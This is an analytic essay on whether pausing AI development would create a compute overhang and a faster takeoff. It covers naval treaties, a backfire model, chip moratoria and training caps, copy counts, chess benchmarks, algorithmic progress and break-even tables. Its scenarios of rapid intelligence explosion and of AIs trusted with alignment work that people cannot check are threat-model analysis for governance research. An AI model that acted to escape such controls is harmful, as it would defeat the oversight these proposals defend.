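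Heninger looked into the example and found figures for total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. A specialist in naval history then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, and at some points wrong by a factor of ten. Heninger also thought that a navy's size mostly reflects how much a government wants to spend on it. Another participant similarly argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war.

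The naval treaties are better evidence about how agreements fail. Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually withdrew. An AI agreement that ended this way would satisfy the first of AI Impacts' conditions, and the countries involved would have a strong reason to use all the hardware they had.

Other objections concern how far the search's findings apply to AI. One reader suggested that many technologies have no overhang because their progress depends on research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Another claimed that AI has already had overhangs, because researchers with better hardware have often quickly beaten earlier results with methods that the old machines couldn't run.

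Heninger also had few real tests, because outside events rarely stop a technology for years while its inputs improve. For alcohol, he lacked the data he needed. His search is a good reason not to assume that technologies normally return quickly to their old trend. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI companies kept their chips, staff and customers throughout a pause. Heninger still considered an overhang plausible, but not the most likely result.

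### A model in which pausing backfires

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* measures AI capability by adding up orders of magnitude from spending on training, compute per dollar and software efficiency. Developers can increase each of these only up to a limit. Takeoff begins when the total reaches 36, equivalent to 10^36 operations at a fixed level of efficiency, and ends when all three reach their limits.

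Because takeoff always begins at the same total, drawing less from one pool means drawing more from the others. If software research stops while spending and hardware continue to grow, AI reaches the threshold with better chips and larger budgets, but with many software improvements still undiscovered. AI researchers can then find those improvements quickly. In the model, the pool of software improvements has the greatest effect on takeoff speed.

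Spending more on training also lets a lab run more AI researchers. If the length of a training run stays the same, spending 100 times more lets a lab train a model ten times larger on ten times more data, and the same machines can then run ten times as many copies of it. Spending 10,000 times more therefore allows 100 times as many copies. The analysis assumes that this many more copies produce only ten times as much research, so software research becomes ten times faster.

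The post's calculation triples the rate at which labs draw on the spending pool before takeoff, rather than simulating a pause. Without the effect of extra copies, the maximum speed of takeoff rises by about 10 percent, from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. With that effect, it more than doubles, from 24 to 52. The author infers that pausing software research would have a similar effect, since it would also leave more software improvements unused at the start of takeoff.

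The author calls these numbers illustrative and chose some of the inputs arbitrarily, partly to make takeoff start around 2040. Most of the increase comes from the extra copies, and the author says the model could greatly overestimate their effect. The result also disappears if labs would reach their maximum spending before takeoff anyway. Because the model covers only the speed of takeoff, it leaves out any benefit from safety research done during the additional time.

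A commenter objected that the spending pool isn't fixed, because global spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years. Raising spending early would give the pool less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefit of an early increase. Another commenter argued that technical limits determine the speed of takeoff only if nobody controls development. If a pause helped governments gain that control, they could keep AI progress far slower than the technology allowed.

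A cap on training runs would restrain spending but not software research, so the model gives little support to the claim that a cap makes takeoff faster. If the cap lasted until takeoff began, developers would already have found more of the possible software improvements and would have fewer AI copies to find the rest, so takeoff would be slower. They would lose much of that benefit if the cap ended just before takeoff and they immediately increased their spending. The model is mainly an argument against stopping software research while everything else continues.

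The author also suggests reducing the number of copies directly, by surrounding a model with elaborate software that makes it more capable but much more expensive to run. Developers might then have ten expensive AI researchers in 2029 instead of 10,000 cheaper ones in 2030. This would reduce C/R by raising R, but the first AI researchers would also arrive a year earlier.

### Designing a pause with less overhang

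A government that wants to pause AI can limit the buildup by stopping chip production, by raising the limits in small steps, or by making stored compute hard to misuse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips, which would be feasible because chip factories are large, expensive and fragile. The stock of compute could then only shrink as chips wore out, so the growth formula would no longer apply. The paper suggests that this might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without controls on existing chips or research. Engineers could still improve chip designs during the moratorium, but manufacturers would need time afterward to produce the new chips in large numbers.

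Aguirre would let chip production continue but limit how people use the chips. He proposes an initial cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation behind any AI output, including training. No AI system had used that much when he wrote in March 2025. A second cap would limit a running AI system to 10^20 operations per second, which he estimates is equivalent to roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This second cap, which most pause proposals lack, would prevent a developer from putting unlimited stored compute into one connected system, though many separate systems could still run.

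The chips would help enforce the caps. Manufacturers can build in security features that make a chip work only with approved partners, or only for as long as a regulator keeps renewing its license. A company that broke the rules might then own plenty of compute but be unable to use it. Aguirre admits that the caps would become harder to maintain as hardware got cheaper and algorithms improved, and he would let regulators lower them to compensate. His plan would also let the United States end the pause early by lifting its own restrictions if other countries refused to adopt similar ones.

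The MIRI treaty is much stricter. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, would exceed the limit. Companies could keep running existing AI systems, but any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

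A limit this low creates a training-compute overhang on the first day. A lab that had already completed a run of 10^26 operations would be limited to runs a hundredth that size, although its staff would still know how to do the larger run and the chips would still exist. If the treaty collapsed early, that lab could catch up more easily than one training at that scale for the first time. Aguirre's training cap would create no such gap at the start, but it would let developers get closer to dangerous systems.

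Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10^22 operations would, after a little over four years, produce as capable a model as a run of 10^24 does at the start. Labs could then train such a model without any monitoring. A single discovery can also bring a sudden gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of progress at the usual rate. If progress continued long enough, people could train dangerous AI on ordinary home computers, which governments might be unable to monitor and which Scher and colleagues think they shouldn't monitor.

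By contrast, the backfire model and Forethought's proposal favor letting software improve, so that fewer discoveries remain for a sudden takeoff. Which approach is better depends largely on how long the pause can last. If it will probably end within a few years, steady software progress leaves developers with less to exploit when it does. If governments intend to hold AI below a certain level for decades, they can't let algorithms improve indefinitely, because eventually even a small amount of compute would be enough to exceed that level.

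The treaty tracks new chips and keeps existing ones in service, so a hardware overhang will remain. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and their supply chain could force such a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, which would give other countries time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose to rely on inspections and enforcement instead, to preserve the benefits of current AI and make the treaty easier to accept.

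A planned end to a pause causes less trouble than a collapse. AI Impacts recommends a ceiling that rises gradually, or a permanent system of safety tests for large training runs, rather than a limit that expires. A ceiling that doubled every two and a half years from the start would keep up with Belrose's estimate of chip improvement, so only growth in spending would create a gap. The MIRI treaty has no end date. It suggests lifting restrictions after alignment researchers have a record of success over several years and governments have set up a globally monitored project to continue development. Permission to use the accumulated compute would then go first to that project instead of to every lab at once.

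## What a breakthrough could do with spare hardware

When a pause ends or someone finds a missing idea, developers with spare compute can run more copies of the new AI, run each copy faster, or train a larger system. All three uses have limits, and developers would have much of that spare compute even without a pause.

### Copies, speed and size

Running more copies is the quickest option, because the software already exists and needs only free chips. But because of the serial bottleneck that Sandberg described, each extra copy adds less than the one before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a simple formula for this. At a given level of software, the pace of further software progress is proportional to

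N^0.3 × v^0.5 × E^0.5,

where N is the number of AI researchers, v is the speed at which each one thinks, and E is the compute available for experiments. Thirty times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times faster. Researchers who think 30 times faster make it 5.5 times faster. The exponents are little more than informed guesses, but speed beats numbers whenever parallel work has diminishing returns.

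Spare chips can run more copies of a system more easily than they can make one copy faster, because extra chips speed up a computation only where its steps can run in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to happen in order, a thousand times as many chips could run a thousand copies but would make a single copy only 9.9 times faster, and no number of chips could make it more than ten times faster. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum post from December 2018, argues that nobody knows whether a superintelligence's main algorithms would run well in parallel, and that finding efficient ways to split them up would be a long project.

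Forethought cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that a million-fold increase in effective compute would bring a thousand times as many AI copies, each significantly more capable but thinking only four times faster. Effective compute counts better software as if it were more hardware.

Training a larger system takes longer than the other ways of using spare hardware. In principle, a lab whose cluster has grown a hundredfold could repeat a 100-day training run in one day, or spend 100 days on a run that uses a hundred times as much compute. Each copy of the larger model needs more compute to run, so the lab can run fewer copies than it could at the old size. Training the larger model also requires more data, which more chips do not automatically supply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats data as a separate input to AI capability.

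Spare compute helps less outside the data center. The 2018 post points out that new technologies also need prototypes and factories, which take time to build no matter how fast a superintelligence can think.

### What the training cluster can run

Shulman and Sandberg claim that a hardware-limited AI would leave little room for extra copies. This assumes that building an AI takes about as much hardware as running one. Today training takes far more hardware than running does, as the rough estimates for GPT-4 showed.

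Suppose a training run uses 5 × 10^26 operations over 100 days. That is 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 5.8 × 10^19 operations per second. If one copy of the finished model uses 10^13 operations per second, the cluster can run

(5.8 × 10^19) / 10^13 = 5.8 million copies.

This assumes the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. If they are a tenth as efficient, the cluster can run 580,000 copies.

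The figure of 10^13 fits a model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, that writes five tokens per second. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly the speed at which people read. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data, and running takes two per parameter for each token the model processes. The number of parameters therefore cancels out:

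copies = 3 × training tokens / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy).

In the example, the developers trained on about 83 trillion tokens. A model twice as large, trained on the same data in the same time, would need a cluster twice as big, and that cluster could run the same number of copies.

A human-level AI might need much more than 10^13 operations per second. Forethought uses an estimate of 10^24 operations for a human brain's lifetime of learning, which is about 10^15 per second when spread over 30 years. Developers might also get better results by letting each copy think longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved models as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, but made them substantially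 more expensive to run.

| Operations per second for one copy | Copies at equal efficiency | Copies at a tenth of the efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.8 million | 580,000 |
| 10^15 | 58,000 | 5,800 |
| 10^17 | 580 | 58 |

The 2010 assumption would hold only if one copy used nearly the whole cluster, which is millions of times more compute than in the first row. That could happen if the first human-level AI were a slow, elaborate system that tried huge numbers of approaches to each problem, but current models work very differently.

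The first row is in line with some published projections. Forethought imagines an AI company starting with 30,000 AI researchers that each think 30 times faster than a person, which would take about as much computing as 900,000 researchers at human speed. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts far more, with "hundreds of millions of AGIs" automating AI research. At 10^13 operations per second each, 100 million copies would need about 17 clusters like the one in the example.

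A pause would multiply the number of copies of a model that a lab could run, but that number would already be large without one. If spending on clusters grew half as fast as usual during a five-year cap on training runs, compute would grow about 40-fold. A lab that could have run 580,000 copies of a model without the cap could then run 23 million. On a logarithmic scale, 580,000 is nearly 80 percent of the way from one copy to 23 million. If the lab had started with only 5,800 copies, that share would be about 70 percent.

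Forty times as much hardware can still matter. In Forethought's formula, running 40 times as many copies makes software progress about three times faster, and using 40 times as much compute for experiments makes it another six times faster. The surplus from a pause may therefore matter more for testing ideas than for running extra copies.

### The chess measurements

A breakthrough can also create an overhang by reducing R, the compute that one copy needs. Chess is convenient for measuring this because programs have played it for decades and the Elo scale rates both people and programs. The LessWrong user hippke measured it in the August 2020 post *Measuring hardware overhang*.

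In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. To find out how little hardware a modern program would have needed, hippke tested Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016. Over 10,000 matches, it played slower versions of itself and some older programs, with limits on how many positions it could examine. hippke then worked out which old processors could examine that many positions in a tournament game.

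The chess program Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at 68 million instructions per second. A 486 desktop processor from 1994 ran about 70 million. On this measure, a cheap computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. hippke estimated that better algorithms were worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute overall, or about ten years of hardware progress.

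The 1994 date now looks too early. In a comment on *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke acknowledged that the test gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486 at the time. A 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, used direct measurements of how fast old processors ran Stockfish instead of estimates based on their general speed, and found that the program reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer from 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006, so a gap of roughly ten years remains.

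The follow-up also shows how quickly the gains from extra compute shrink in chess. Cutting the number of positions per move from 17.5 million to about 68,000, a factor of 256, lowered Stockfish 8's rating by only 500 points. A further 16-fold cut lowered it by another 899. Extra hardware therefore helps a program much more if the program has very little hardware to begin with.

Neural networks did worse on old machines. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a Pentium processor from the 1990s, but Stockfish 8 reached the same level with about half the compute. Some old machines could not have run the larger networks at all. hippke concluded that if AGI depends on special chips or large memories, developers can't use the world's stock of older computers for it, so the overhang is smaller.

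In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguished new software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because programmers have adapted it to bigger machines. To measure the difference, he proposed testing new programs on old hardware and old programs on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke ran the second test by comparing Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older program needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one, while good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster. hippke credited algorithms with 50 to 70 percent of the improvement in those eight years, though all the games were very short.

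These results show that current software can leave much of a computer's capability unused, even in a field programmers have studied for decades, but not that the missing software tends to arrive all at once. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that chess programs improved mostly through many small tricks specific to chess, so nobody experienced the ten-year gap as a sudden jump. The commenter also thought chess was unrepresentative of AI, because single discoveries have transformed some problems, while nearly all the progress on others has come from hardware.

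Chess also provides little evidence about training. Another commenter thought it implausible that anyone could have trained the networks behind the strongest modern programs on 20-year-old hardware. An old computer might have run some of those networks, but training them would have required a much bigger one.

### Do better algorithms need more compute?

If researchers can find better algorithms without more compute, they can keep developing them during a cap on training runs and use them when it ends. One study estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find out where that gain came from.

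One research team began with a small transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network the transformer replaced. When the team included published estimates for improvements it had not tested, the total gain was still below a factor of 100.

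They then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that the transformer was 352 times more efficient than the LSTM. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these make a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain came from the transformer and the better balance, the two changes whose value depends on scale.

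If this pattern continues, a cap on training runs would also slow algorithmic progress, as AI Impacts suspected. Researchers might even reject a useful method because it makes small models worse. They would then have fewer proven improvements ready when the cap ended.

But any improvement they did find whose savings grow with scale would make the jump larger. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 3 in a training run of 10^26 operations and a factor of 10 in a run of 10^28. A lab that moves from the smaller run to the larger one uses 100 times more compute, and its new model is as good as the old design would have been with 10^29 operations. Labs already use the transformer, so it can't provide this surprise again.

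The team extrapolated a long way from its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The result depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have performed at sizes nobody trained. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning models became important.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), however, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett listed 36 algorithmic innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips, or under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise argues that some advances do not depend on compute, and cites DeepSeek-V3 as a nearly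 state-of-the-art model built with limited hardware.

Both findings can be true, because Barnett counted innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measured how much each one contributed. Half the innovations may account for far less than half the improvement. A small lab can also adopt an idea that a richer lab discovered, so DeepSeek's success doesn't prove that the whole field could have advanced as quickly on small clusters.

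Even the overall speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, it would have fallen 9-fold on the lowest estimate and 3,600-fold on the highest.

Some researchers expect a breakthrough that would make the scaling evidence irrelevant. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence is still undiscovered, and that an AI based on it would need "frighteningly little training compute." It cites the human brain as evidence that this is possible. Forethought estimates that human learning takes 10^24 operations. If a new method could train a human-level AI with that many, the cluster in the earlier example could do it in under five hours, and a thousandth of the cluster could do it in about 200 days.

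That would be a very large overhang, and much of it would already exist. The obstacle would be a missing idea, as in the 2010 version of the argument. A cap on large training runs would not delay the idea or stop anyone from using it, because a training run that used it would be too small to reach most proposed limits.

### Would a shortage of experiments hold back AI researchers?

Millions of AI researchers are of limited use if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If research labor and experimental compute are substitutes, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but if they are complements, each is of little use without the other.

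The table uses Forethought's definition of full automation, in which 30 AIs thinking 30 times faster replace each human researcher, so research labor grows 900-fold. It weights labor and experiments equally and doesn't account for the inefficiency of working in parallel.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 900 times the labor | The same, with 10 times the compute for experiments as well |
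|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times | 20 times |
| 1 | 30 times | 95 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 240 times | 275 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, automation alone barely helps, but tenfold spare hardware multiplies the result by almost ten. With an elasticity of 2, research speeds up enormously even without spare hardware, and the extra chips add only about 14 percent. The overhang argument therefore depends on experiments being a bottleneck. If they are not, an intelligence explosion could happen on the chips developers already had, and preventing a surplus would do little to slow it.

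The evidence is mixed on whether labor can substitute for compute in AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labor were substitutes in their basic model, but became complements when they took into account that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, an earlier forecasting scenario that Forethought cites, guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40 percent. This suggests that the two are substitutes, but the researchers were imagining a change much smaller than a 900-fold increase in labor.

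Forethought assumes an elasticity of 1 and holds compute constant after AI takes over the research. It still gives about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years of progress would. These estimates depend on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

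Data on image recognition suggest that r is about 1.4. Forethought raises this to 4, because better software also makes AI researchers more capable, and then lowers it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing. It lowers r again to 1.7, because researchers would have no larger machines on which to look for new methods. Finally, it lowers r to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, because improvements become harder to find.

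A stock of unused chips would partly cancel the two deductions for hardware, which together take r from 4 to 1.7. Because the median is so close to 1, this could determine whether progress speeds up or dies away. The adjustments are rough, though, and Forethought has little confidence in the specific numbers.

Recent work has not resolved the issue. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labor can replace human labor, but deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that growth toward infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. It emphasizes how long each cycle of improvement takes, from better AI to better research to the next AI. Spare chips could shorten that cycle by speeding up training, but the cycle would still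 take at least as long as the steps that have to happen in order.

### A surplus can be used only once

A company can switch its chips from serving customers to AI research only once. After that, its compute grows only as fast as it can add chips, and any further acceleration has to come from better software.

Developers may also have used up the surplus before human-level AI arrives. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that anyone with a promising AI would already be running it on nearly the best hardware available, because keeping it on weak machines until it was almost finished would mean forgoing gains. Labs can also already run large numbers of slightly weaker AIs on the clusters that trained them. Copies of the first human-level model therefore replace AIs that were nearly as good, so the improvement is smaller than the number of copies suggests.

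This is a strong objection to expecting a jump while developers are free to use their chips. It is weaker against the claim that a pause would cause a jump, because a law can forbid profitable uses of those chips. Under a cap on training, developers could still run as many copies of existing models as they liked, which would use part of the surplus. But they could not train the larger models that their chips would allow, so the rest of the surplus would remain when the cap ended.

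Software may have more room for improvement than hardware. Forethought guesses that when AI can first automate AI research, training could still become between a million and 10^16 times more efficient before reaching any fundamental limit. It concedes that weaker AI systems might find the easiest improvements first, leaving less for a sudden explosion. When it modeled AI taking over research gradually, it still concluded that more than three years of progress in one year is likely and more than ten is unlikely.

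## Whether the time gained is worth a faster takeoff

A pause that creates an overhang gives people more time before takeoff and less time during it. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time they gain and lose, and on what they can do with a year in each period.

### Why a sharp transition is dangerous

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that a sharp transition would find societies unprepared, leave too little time for safety work and tempt people to cut corners in order to be first. A faster takeoff strengthens that temptation by making a lead more valuable. If one lab is three months ahead of its closest rival, it will be an eighth of the way through a two-year takeoff when the rival starts, but will already have finished a three-month one. Delaying a month for extra safety tests therefore looks like a bigger sacrifice in the short takeoff. A cap on training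 runs could make this worse because, as AI Impacts notes, it lets other labs catch up with the leaders. Several labs might then start level when the cap ended.

AI Impacts also asks how much better it is for two years of progress to be spread over two years than to arrive all at once at the end. If progress is gradual, governments, standard-setters and auditors can practice on weaker systems. Most of that preparation requires the public to be using the systems, although alarming demonstrations can partly substitute for public use. Safety researchers need only access, which a lab can give them without releasing the systems.

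A faster takeoff can reduce some risks. Gan separates the danger of operating an AI system, which builds up for as long as the system is in use, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. In his main model, the second danger depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. With the same safety knowledge, a faster takeoff would then be safer because people would spend less time exposed to each system. The main harm from speed here is that researchers have less time to learn, so whether the time gained is worth a faster takeoff depends on what they learn in early and late years.

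### Christiano on faster progress now

In a 2023 online exchange, Paul Christiano argued that faster AI progress now tends to slow progress later. He found it plausible that making AI look one year more advanced would bring the end point forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on investment, better chips, trained staff and finished products, which impressive AI speeds up by less than a year because each takes time to build.

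People who hurry AI along therefore lose a year now and get half a year back later. Christiano said this left open how large the effect is and how much time now is worth compared with time later. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the half year recovered exactly makes up for the year lost. If only a quarter of a year came back, a late year would have to be worth four early ones.

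He considered time later in AI development much more valuable than time earlier. Safety research becomes more useful, and more people work on it, as AI gets closer to being dangerous. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, though he thought the average gap was smaller.

Even so, he did not conclude that people should speed AI up. He thought faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but less harmful than it looks if you ignore the time recovered later. He thought the world would probably be in a better position if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because further scaling would be slower by now and people would have had longer to respond. He also said he might eventually judge the progress of 2023 beneficial if good safety work turned out to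 need more advanced systems.

Others in the exchange doubted that progress follows such a fixed course. They argued that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to large general-purpose models, and that without them the field might have settled on methods that are easier to make safe. Another participant described preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies, in which progress did not slow after a large advance. If that is right, faster progress now would not be offset by slower progress later. However, the dataset was small and covered mostly technologies whose growth had not started to level off.

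Christiano's illustration of acceleration also applies to delay. A measure that held AI back by a year would delay the end point by half a year, because developers would partly catch up. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (October 2023), he expected that a long, well-enforced global pause that also covered some computing hardware would significantly reduce risk. He called the effects of a Western pause covering only large training runs "more ambiguous," mainly because it could lead to faster catch-up growth on better hardware and push development into countries with laxer rules.

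### Thresholds and exposure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that hurrying would make the transition gradual. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute argues that intelligence is probably subject to threshold effects, meaning that at some point a small further gain makes a very large difference. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but quick by the standards of evolution, and other animals could not adapt to what followed.

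The site's example for AI is a hypothetical system that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power. Little hardware is left over, so there is no hardware overhang. But the system might be clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs, which could soon allow a thousand smarter AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. According to the site, there is plenty of room for such improvements, because a modern data center uses as much power as a small city, while a human body uses about as much as a large light bulb.

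If this is right, there is little to lose by pausing. Takeoff would be fast anyway, so almost all the available time would come before it. However, the history of human intelligence is weak evidence about where thresholds in AI lie, and animals could not study what was coming or slow it down. The electricity comparison shows that much more efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not how quickly a first AI would find it.

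*Against "argument from overhang risk"* also considers three reasons someone might expect a slow takeoff. The first is that extra intelligence brings sharply diminishing returns. The author finds this implausible, and adds that it would make AI less dangerous and so give people less reason to worry about an overhang. The second is that greater intelligence never brings a sudden change in what a system can do, but the author thinks the large differences between people already contradict this. The third is that people could control the pace by aligning each system before building the next. That would take far more international coordination than the author expects. Governments that could hold back a takeoff might also be able to control how developers used spare hardware after a pause, which would weaken the overhang argument.

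The institute also objects that frequent contact with new AIs does not teach people how to align them. Developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, and nobody knows how to grow one that reliably cares about what its makers intended. The institute says growing more of them as early as possible does not solve this problem, and it calls the idea practically a non sequitur.

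The objection goes too far if it means that researchers learn nothing from stronger systems. They can test whether a method that worked on one model still works on the next, which they can't find out by waiting. But the objection does challenge the assumption that lessons from harmless systems carry over to dangerous ones, and the case for hurrying depends on that assumption.

### Work that must be done in sequence

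In *a note about differential technological development*, Soares gives a separate reason to value early time. Some alignment research can be divided among many people, while some has to happen in order. In his toy example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help.

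If AGI is 26 years away in this example, there is just enough time. Bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if the systems built along the way let people finish all 900 years of divisible work. Soares counts observing the behavior of AI systems as divisible work. Theoretical work that needs the right concepts is more sequential, because researchers may have to develop a flawed framework, train a new generation in it and wait for somebody to find a better one. He expects only a handful of years between the first weak AGI and the end. He thinks people who advance AI to help alignment are using up the time needed for sequential work, which is scarcer.

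A pause can be worthwhile even if it shortens takeoff. Suppose some research projects need 25 years, and takeoff would begin in 22 years and last two. The projects would finish a year too late. If a pause delayed the start of takeoff by five years but shortened it to one year, researchers would have 28 years, enough to finish. Only the total time matters for such projects, because a later year is worth no more to them than an earlier one.

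Readers questioned whether alignment research is like this. One argued that experiments must come first because people reason badly from first principles without feedback from reality. Another observed that engineering goes much faster in wartime, when governments put more people on it. Someone replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because researchers lack a workable plan to divide among themselves.

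Another suggestion was that researchers might not need a complete theory before takeoff. They could align an AI about as capable as a person and have it help align the next one, as long as their methods stayed ahead of the systems' abilities. If those AIs thought much faster than people, they could do some of the sequential work in time. But researchers would have to trust the AIs with work they could not easily check, before they knew how to make AIs trustworthy.

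### A break-even calculation

Suppose a pause adds five years before takeoff and shortens takeoff from two years to one. People gain five early years and lose one late year, so the pause does harm only if a late year is worth more than five early ones. In general, a pause is worthwhile if

early years gained × share of them put to use > late years lost × value of a late year in early years.

The table assumes that people use all the early years.

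| Years added before takeoff | Takeoff shortens from two years to | The pause does harm if a late year is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 months | 10 early years |
| 5 | 1 year | 5 early years |
| 5 | 3 months | 2.9 early years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 early years |
| 10 | 3 months | 5.7 early years |

If a late year is worth two early ones, as in Christiano's illustration, a pause is clearly worthwhile in most rows and breaks even in the fourth. If a late year is worth ten early ones, his figure for most existing safety work, a pause breaks even in the first row and is not worthwhile in the others. The disagreement over this ratio is therefore wide enough to change whether a pause is worthwhile.

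The length of the shortened takeoff matters as much. Suppose a five-year cap on training left developers with four times their original compute. By the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute speeds up an intelligence explosion, a two-year takeoff would then last about nine months, and the delay would break even if a late year were worth four early ones. With 40 times their original compute, takeoff would last less than two months, and the delay would break even if a late year were worth 2.7 early ones.

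Extra hardware can't shorten a two-year takeoff by more than two years, however much accumulates, while a longer pause keeps adding years before takeoff. Even if a year of takeoff is worth ten of those earlier years, a pause that added more than 20 useful years would gain more than it lost. The overhang is therefore a better objection to a moderate pause than to a very long one, unless the added years become less and less useful.

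A commenter on Soares's post valued late time another way, guessing that each doubling of the period between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. If takeoff makes up most of that period, halving the takeoff would lose at most about 1 percent by this estimate, and five extra years of preparation would have to add only slightly more than that to outweigh the loss. Another commenter doubted that the period would exist, because people might build superintelligence before they understood how it worked.

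People could also waste some of the time a pause gains, either because a ban stopped safety research too or because results from weak systems didn't apply to strong ones. If they use only half of the five years, the break-even value falls from five to 2.5. If they use only a fifth, it falls to one, and the pause is harmful if late time is worth any more than early time.

Estimates of how much people would achieve during a pause vary widely. Christiano suggested that very good responsible scaling policies, under which companies stop development when their safeguards fall behind, could cut risk tenfold if backed by international regulation. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* thought it "pretty crazy" to expect so much from a few years' pause, and guessed that a strong international treaty would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe from about 60 percent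 to 50 percent. Christiano replied that a world that had halted a $10 trillion industry for years over safety would put far more than ordinary effort into the problem. He also expected such policies to require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult.

If governments can pause more than once, a second pause during takeoff could stretch a one-year transition back to two years. This would restore the year lost to the faster takeoff, so the first pause would add time with almost no downside. Governments would need much tighter control to do this, since spare hardware would make cheating more rewarding.

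An early pause may also make a later one less likely. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause when it would help more. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance of a one-year pause during takeoff, and the early pause reduced it to 20 percent. The expected loss of late time would rise from one year to 1.3, and the break-even value would fall from five early years to 3.8. If the early pause instead set up inspections and raised the chance to 80 percent, the expected loss would fall to 0.7 years and the break-even value would rise to 7.1.

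### When Bostrom would pause

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence compares building it to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. The paper considers only people already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence could cut death rates at every age to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would give these people a higher life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

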